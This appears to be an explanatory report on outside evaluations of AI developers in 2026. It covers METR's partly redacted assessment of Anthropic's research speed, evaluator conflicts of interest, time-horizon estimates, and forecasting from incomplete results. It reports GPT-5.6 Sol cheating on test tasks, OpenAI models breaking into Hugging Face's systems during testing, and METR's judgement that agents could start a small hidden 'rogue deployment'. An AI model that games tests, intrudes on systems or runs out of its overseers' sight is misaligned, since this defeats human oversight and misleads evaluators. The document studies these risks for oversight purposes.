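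### Evaluators' own conflicts of interest

Evaluators can have reasons to go easy on a developer even when the contract lets them publish freely. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may find it harder to get access to the next model. One reader argued in a comment on METR's pilot that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Money creates a similar problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or in credits for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. That removes the incentive to reach a particular conclusion in the current assessment, but a paid evaluator may still want to be hired again. Goodfire's position is more complicated because, according to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down.

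METR is funded by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, which it would otherwise have to buy. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

Personal ties are harder to manage. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff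 for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Some evaluators may also hope to work for a developer one day. Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between certain jobs, can reduce the temptation to please a future employer. OpenAI's rules for the four assessors include them. Charnock and colleagues recommend them for a different reason, to protect trade secrets that an evaluator might take to a rival.

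Gyges's point about authority is hard to answer, because METR can work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees. METR's publications give less support to the claim that its ties make it too soft. In their October review, which METR published while Anthropic still had a veto, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

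### Is limited access better than none?

Evaluators reply that the public learns more from a limited assessment than from none, as long as its limits are clearly stated. METR stood by the conclusions of its pilot despite the compromises, and called the exercise an excellent step towards a model that others could repeat. Apollo Research wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work was an essential part of the deal.

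The October review is good evidence for this view. METR had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report, including past examples of worrying behavior and how the company's monitoring had responded. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items, and it told readers that two risks were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. Nobody without inside access could have given that warning, though readers still had to trust METR on the details.

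The argument is weaker when readers don't see the limits. A company can announce that outsiders have assessed its models, and many people will never read the paragraph about redactions. If an evaluator quits without saying so publicly, there is no such paragraph. Even a careful reader may be unable to judge a conclusion without the evidence behind it, which is why Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying on opaque judgement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence decisions.

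Evaluators could also hold out for better terms, but any one of them that did so would risk the company turning to a less demanding evaluator. Outside pressure also contributed a lot to the improvements of late 2026. Altman promised employee-like access after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal testing, and after Anthropic had made a similar promise.

Transluce can put some pressure on OpenAI from within their agreement by making refusals public. During its six weeks, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

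## What could the public check in METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic?

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic contains one measurement that outsiders can partly check and several conclusions that they mostly have to take on trust. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A careful reader can still learn a fair amount from the rest, though more about the speed of progress than about its cause.

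### What METR saw at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the processing used to train models), headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which also includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

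*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed METR more than METR had expected to see, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models for this assessment. It took their scores from Anthropic's records, so a reader who accepts METR's figures is also trusting Anthropic's testing. Epoch AI's reruns suggest that developers usually report accurate scores for released models, at least on a simple test, but the public can't test models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

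### How Anthropic's capabilities index works

The published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's method, which Anthropic adapted, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. This puts an old model and a new one on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both, as long as models in between share some benchmarks with each.

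The index ranks models fairly reliably, but the distances between their scores depend on assumptions. Suppose three models, each released a year after the last, score 100, 110 and 129. The index rose by 10 points in the first year and 19 in the second, so progress was 1.9 times as fast in the second year. Another analyst might assume that hard tasks are closer together in difficulty, which could shrink every gap above 110 by 30%. The second year's gain would then be 13.3 points, and progress would be only 1.3 times as fast, although the ranking would be the same.

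An analyst also needs a date for each model. METR learned when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which outsiders normally don't know. The dates have to be comparable across models. If an analyst dated older models by their public launch and newer ones by their first internal use two months before launch, 14 months of progress would look like 12.

### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

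METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about task difficulty, which METR tested separately. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa adds that most of them fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the index alone is weaker evidence than the interval suggests.

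The figure also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be a better guide to real ability. If Anthropic still offers its older models, outsiders could test the first explanation by rerunning them on public benchmarks. The second is harder to test because developers don't publish how they tune their models.

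The ratio depends on the earlier pace used as the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could inflate the ratio. If the recent pace is right but the normal earlier pace was 25% higher than measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

It is also hard to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Suppose the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. Anthropic might have begun to improve its models faster, or it might have gained 9 points from one unusually good model and otherwise continued at its old pace. Over two years, a lasting acceleration would add 38 points, and a single jump would add 29.

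Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could make a case for a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that the internal models on METR's graph rule this out. Including those models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. METR was more cautious and said only that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible. The most useful points on the graph belong to models the public couldn't test, and readers can see them only because Anthropic let METR publish them under anonymous labels.

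### Which findings can a reader check?

The findings differ a great deal in how much support readers can see.

| Finding | What it rests on | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | A published graph of scores and dates | Refit the trend roughly, but not recompute the scores |
| Other analysis choices give 1.1 to 2.9 | The same scores, plus results on separate benchmarks | Try different models and starting dates, but not different assumptions about task difficulty |
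| Staff feel about 12 times faster at their own work | Informal polls that METR described | Compare the answer with other figures |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Anthropic's internal figures | Take METR's word |
| No clear bottleneck stands in the way of further acceleration | An analysis that Anthropic redacted | Take METR's word |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast overall | METR's judgement, from the index and the redacted evidence | Check that it is compatible with the index |
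| About 80% of the acceleration is due to AI | METR's subjective estimate | Take METR's word |

The overall figure of about two is close to the figure from the index alone. METR said it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3, a range similar to that of its alternative analyses. The redacted evidence therefore doesn't seem to have changed METR's central estimate much, though it probably made METR more confident that the acceleration was real. A reader who ignores that evidence can still reach a similar figure, but with more doubt about the low end.

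Even if the figure of two is correct, it applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Benchmarks consist almost entirely of such tasks. Progress on open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run next, may be slower.

The redacted evidence matters much more for the 80% figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI now explains most of the faster pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, so even an expert there had to rely on the assessment team for this point.

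The evidence that readers can see is mixed on how much AI contributed to the speed-up. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is an important alternative explanation. But it thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. But another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them.

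In its post, METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR stated that this table and its notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers, who must trust METR's interpretation of the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it. Another expert might have read the evidence differently, and METR's own team was not unanimous on the overall pace. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

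### A rough check from staff productivity

Outsiders can at least check whether the published figures are consistent with each other. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer for October was about 12 times. Cotra explains why this may be consistent with models improving only twice as fast, although the two figures seem to conflict.

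In Cotra's simple model, AI capabilities grow partly because developers use more computing to train models and partly because researchers find better methods. Faster researchers speed up only the second part. They also need computing to test their ideas, so if labor and computing for experiments matter equally, work done *u* times as fast produces better methods only about √*u* times as fast. With *c* for the growth that came from extra training compute and *m* for the growth that came from better methods, the overall speed-up is

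$$\frac{c + m\sqrt{u}}{c + m}$$

If better methods and computing used to contribute equally, a 12-fold productivity gain gives an overall speed-up of about 2.2. If better methods contributed twice as much as computing, the speed-up is 2.6. Cotra adds that new methods get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which would lower both figures. So the poll is compatible with METR's estimate of about two.

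It isn't strong support, though. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its earlier research had found that people struggle to answer similar questions accurately. If employees overestimated their gain threefold and were really 4 times as fast, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the productivity gain, so it isn't independent evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

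### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions on commercial grounds and warned that the redacted details could help rivals speed up. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

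Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. METR had seen detailed measurements from two stages of training, and a rival could use them to learn which methods worked. People who think AI development is already moving too fast could also argue on safety grounds for keeping such information from spreading. But METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and readers can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies. Headcount figures, for example, would probably give a rival little technical help, but the public doesn't know exactly what Anthropic removed.

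Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's review of another part of the August 2026 risk report, although it held a veto. But Jurkovic and colleagues described that review as relatively lightweight, and they had based it only on the internal risk report. In these two cases, the amount Anthropic redacted depended more on how much sensitive material METR had seen than on Anthropic's contractual powers. Evaluators with deeper access may therefore reach conclusions that are better informed but harder for the public to check.

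### The public and private versions of the August risk report

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

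The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers from this version to calculate the research speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

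The public wording was accurate as a summary of the central estimate, but it would also have been accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- The company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research.
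- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing or other inputs.

The public version showed that Anthropic put itself below 2, but not that its central estimate was almost 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists this threshold for automated AI research as updated since its previous report.

Some of the apparent disagreement about the factor of 2 may come from different comparisons. According to Benzinga, Anthropic's public claim compared its pace with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic's pace in October with its earlier pace. If METR's figures are right, and Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2 with AI causing 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2, and AI is multiplying it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not yet doubled its speed, even though it was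 moving twice as fast as before. The real multiplier is probably somewhat higher than 1.7, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period.

In its companion review of this part of the risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, working from the public documents, concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold by November. In the documents it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

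### METR's review of the February report

In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR examined the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poorly framed questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is the kind of acceleration METR reported in November.

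METR also found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The effect of such a mistake depends on the size of the survey. Suppose an employer asks 16 people a yes-or-no question, and 15 answer no while one leaves it blank. Even if 18% of all staff would say yes, 15 out of 15 answers would be no about one time in 20. If the blank is counted as a sixteenth no, the same probability corresponds to 17% of staff. The small sample is a much bigger problem than the miscount, unless the person who skipped the question would have said yes.

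Still, someone who read only Anthropic's summary was unlikely to notice the error, because the survey results were not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions, but that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey, internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers may therefore be unable to check a document's main argument even when it has no visible redactions.

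METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. Outsiders could check some of this reasoning, because Opus 4.6 was on sale and anyone could look for counterexamples. They couldn't do this in November, when the important evidence concerned Anthropic's internal research and models that only its staff could use.

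### The British Parliament's request

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. Byrne gave the company until December 4 to provide the complete report or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

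White (2026) declined to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, sent on the day of the deadline. White gave one reason for all the redactions, the same one Anthropic had given METR, and did not explain each one. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The company accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, which White called "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

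Anthropic's agreement is some evidence that METR got it right, because the company has seen everything METR saw and more. But the conclusion also suited Anthropic in some ways. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Faster progress may appeal to investors and also supports Amodei's case. However, investors could sue a listed company that misled them about its progress, so Anthropic had good reason not to endorse a figure it thought was wrong.

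Byrne (2026) replied to White the same day, in a letter with the same title. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

This answers White's reason well, because a parliamentary committee doesn't develop AI models. Anthropic could still object that confidential documents sometimes leak. The committee would also need technical advisers to understand much of the material, and would see only METR's account of Anthropic's data. But those advisers could see why METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, and judge whether they would have interpreted the same evidence differently.

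## Why do evaluators sometimes give a bound or a verdict where a number was expected?

A number may be missing because the test couldn't produce a reliable one, not because someone withheld it. This can happen when the model solves nearly every task, when it cheats, or when nobody has found a good way to score the work. METR had all three problems with its time horizon measurements in 2026. Its policy is to publish a horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it can stand behind, so a gap on its chart may only mean that it has no such estimate.

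### How METR estimates a time horizon

When several skilled people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times as the task's length. If three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's passes and failures, which gives the 50% horizon *h* and the slope *β*. Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR gives tasks in large families less weight. A family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

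The fitted curve also gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any other probability *p*:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In March 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

To get the confidence interval, METR recalculates the horizon many times. Each time, it draws task families at random from the suite, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and then draws tasks and attempts in the same way. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

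### Why the estimate loses precision as models improve

The method works best when a model passes most short tasks and fails most long ones, and when many tasks are near the length where it goes from mostly passing to mostly failing. By 2026, few tasks were left that the leading models failed. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that people had finished most tasks in the original suite within 8 hours. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, up from 14, but only five took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and none took over 30.

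Five tasks can't reliably separate strong models. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each task and another has an 80% chance. The weaker model would solve at least four of the five about 19% of the time, and the stronger one would solve three or fewer about 26% of the time.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When few of the tasks tested are near that length, the estimate depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks that take a person 4 hours. Its 50% horizon would be 16 hours with a slope of 1 and 40 hours with a slope of 0.6.

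Results on very short tasks affect the slope of the fitted curve. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve steeper.

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, and the horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. The choice of tasks mattered more. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut its horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

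Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is barely above the roughly 5 hours of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, while the high end already far exceeds the 24 hours Cotra had predicted for the best model at the end of the year.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a bound at the edge of the test

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's estimate was higher than that, so METR reported "at least 16 hours". That figure is the top of the range in which METR trusts its test, not the lower limit of the confidence interval, which ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper limit is well beyond the longest task in the suite, so it comes from extending the curve past all the data.

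The upper limit for Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model, was even higher. Someone with only the two intervals could hardly tell which model was better.

If METR had led with its central estimate, readers who understood the interval could have judged the estimate for themselves, but many others would have quoted it alone. METR did publish the unreliable figures in its next difficult case.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three figures, none of them robust

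METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had run in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
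|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is almost six years of work.

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures is too harsh if the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed.

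Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 6 honest passes, 8 honest failures and 6 cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those attempts are excluded, and 60% if cheating counts as success. On these tasks alone, only counting cheating as success would put the model's 50% horizon above 16 hours.

Cheating had made less difference for GPT-5.4, where rejecting the suspect successes roughly halved the estimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

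OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but there is no sign that OpenAI removed a better number. METR published the results of all three treatments and explained why it trusted none of them.

### The November 2026 update: longer and more open-ended tasks

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results with its new, longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. This roughly fits the earlier results, since growth at that rate from 12 hours in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, would give about 46 hours in September, when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra.

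Longer tasks let a test measure more capable models, but it is harder to establish how long those tasks take humans. Timing five people on one 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work, so evaluators have good reason to rely on estimates. In its March analysis of the older suite, METR found that about 80% of such estimates fell within a factor of four of the true time. With errors of that size, a task estimated at 40 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 160. METR also thought that the times for most of the longest tasks were probably overestimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. But when it capped every task in that suite at 8 hours, recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%.

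Kinniment and colleagues published robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics with the new estimates. A month earlier, Fithian had recommended reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as test suites add longer tasks. A simple diagnostic plots models' success rates against the time tasks take humans. That time is a good guide to difficulty if success keeps falling as tasks get longer. But if models do as well on 80-hour tasks as on 20-hour ones, a horizon in that range mostly reflects how the evaluator labelled the tasks.

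METR also added tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR reported the evaluation-design results partly as verdicts. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These labels don't show how large the improvement was. They are also hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless METR's bar is lower than usefulness. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

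Evaluators sometimes lack a number partly because a time horizon needs tasks with a clear pass or fail. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) considered whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager. It concluded that there was no right answer, because none of its tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person. The method therefore didn't define a number for METR to report or withhold in this case.

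### How a safety framework leads to a verdict

Developers' safety frameworks usually set thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises extra precautions. Evaluators then need to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and an imprecise measurement can be enough for that. If a framework set its threshold at a horizon of 200 hours, an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours would be good evidence that the model was below it.

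Real thresholds are rarely easy to compare with a score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to judge whether the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It couldn't decide from time horizons of 11, 71 and over 270 hours. METR concluded that the model fell short because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that it was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. Relying on the trend is reasonable while progress is steady, but it would fail for a model that broke the trend, and thresholds matter most for such models.

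Developers can often rule out a dangerous ability by testing the model on an easier task. A model that can't complete a small research project probably can't run a large one. But completing the small project doesn't show that it can run the large one, so a developer whose model passes every test has to look for other evidence.

Anthropic had nearly reached this point by November 2025, when its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 described all of its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. The card also reported heavy users' estimates of how much the model sped up their own work. The median was about 2x and the mean was above 3x, which suggests that a few people gave much higher estimates. For Opus 4.6, the company's case in February 2026 relied partly on the staff survey that METR criticised. METR's summary in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 later that year also drew on more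 than benchmark scores.

Staff see how a model copes with messy, unfinished work that benchmarks leave out. But in a METR trial published in 2025, programmers tended to overestimate how much AI helped them. Many participants were new to the AI tool they used, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's more experienced staff. Those staff may also be biased in favour of their company's models.

Anthropic's current threshold, that AI doubles the pace of progress, also calls for judgement. A benchmark can help measure the pace, but it can't show how fast the company would have moved without AI.

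A verdict can also capture what a score misses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

### What makes a verdict usable

To use a verdict, a reader needs to know the threshold, the tests considered, what result would have changed the conclusion, and who made the judgement. Two verdicts from 2026 included some of this information.

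| Item | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Anthropic on its research speed, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Critical" for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework | Progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI |
| Tests considered | METR's task suite, other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend | Tests that were starting to saturate, and internal evidence that outsiders couldn't see |
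| Result that would have changed it | None named, though scores far above the best existing models probably would have | An overall speed-up of 2 or more |
| Who judged | METR, in a post that OpenAI had to approve | Anthropic, with a later review by METR |

Evaluators most easily overlook the result that would have changed the verdict. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is above a threshold, and then hears that the developer has judged it to be below. If the developer's method correctly clears 95% of the models that are below the threshold, and wrongly clears a share *a* of those above it, the chance that this model is above the threshold is now

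$$\frac{0.2a}{0.2a + 0.8 \times 0.95}$$

If the method wrongly clears 30% of dangerous models, the reader's estimate of the chance that this model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 7%. If it wrongly clears 90% of them, the estimate falls only to 19%. A survey that would have come out the same way for almost any model is therefore weak evidence, however many people took part.

A developer can help by committing to a test in advance. It might say that it will treat the threshold as crossed if a model completes two of five projects that normally take its researchers a month. This would also make it harder to raise the standard after seeing the results.

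Specific wording makes a verdict easier to test. In its *Progress Report* (2026) on AI agents inside four companies in early 2026, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR based its assessment of the agents' abilities on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies and public evidence, including the absence of certain incidents. A company could test part of the conclusion by staging such an investigation and seeing whether its agents escaped notice.

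Readers also need to know whether anyone could have blocked or changed the evaluator's conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its post only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of that review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

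## How do forecasters work with incomplete results?

Most forecasts of AI progress start by fitting a line to past results over time and extending it. This works only if the results come from the same test, run the same way, and each has a date and a margin of error. The results must also include failures, because leaving them out makes models look more capable than they are. Published results rarely meet all these conditions, so forecasters fill the gaps with conversions, bounds and judgement.

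Combining results from different tests can badly distort a forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts models' 50% time horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected about a fourfold gap. Someone who compared an old figure from METR's suite with a new one from the easily checked tasks would infer more than four doublings that never happened, or about 17 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

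Forecasters can misjudge the pace of progress if they date models inconsistently. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, Anthropic staff had been using Mythos Preview since February 24. A forecaster who dated Opus 4.6 by its release and Mythos Preview by its first internal use would think the improvement took 19 days, although the two public dates are two months apart.

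### What missing scores do to a capabilities index

A capabilities index puts all models on one scale, which partly solves the problem of models being tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each model needs at least four benchmark results to be included. Epoch AI refits all the scores together when new data arrive, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. A forecaster should therefore download the whole series for each update instead of adding new scores to an old copy.

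Each benchmark is informative only about models whose ability roughly matches its difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this range as a window of sensitivity, which is narrow for some benchmarks and wide for others, with random noise added to the scores. Small errors matter a great deal near the top of the scale because, on the index's S-shaped curve, going from 98% to 99% corresponds to about 18 times the capability gain of going from 50% to 51%.

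If a score is missing for a reason unrelated to the result, such as a lack of staff time, the model's index score becomes less precise but isn't biased. If scores are missing because they were poor, the index score will tend to be too high. Suppose a developer runs ten equally informative benchmarks, each of which gives an estimate of the model's capability with a standard deviation of 5 index points. If it publishes only the best four, the average of those estimates will be about 4.5 points too high. The AI Futures Project put the index's growth at 15 points a year in August 2026, so the error equals between three and four months of progress.

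The effect of selective reporting on a trend depends on whether the selection changes. If every model's score is 4.5 points too high, the slope is still correct. But if a developer published all its scores last year and only its best four this year, a real gain of 15 points would look like 19.5, and progress would seem to have sped up by 30%. A change from selective to full reporting would hide a real acceleration.

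To fill the gaps, Epoch runs many benchmarks itself and adds results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. This works for released models, but when only a developer's staff can use a model, the developer's own scores are usually the only ones available.

A forecaster can also fit the index twice, first ignoring the missing scores and then assuming they were poor. Ignoring a missing score amounts to assuming the model would have done about as well as its other scores predict. If both fits give a similar trend, the missing scores don't matter much.

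### How to use "at least 16 hours"

METR put Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours and Mythos Preview's at "at least 16 hours", with two months between the releases. For a model whose horizon grows from $h_1$ to $h_2$ in $m$ months, the doubling time is

$$d = \frac{m}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

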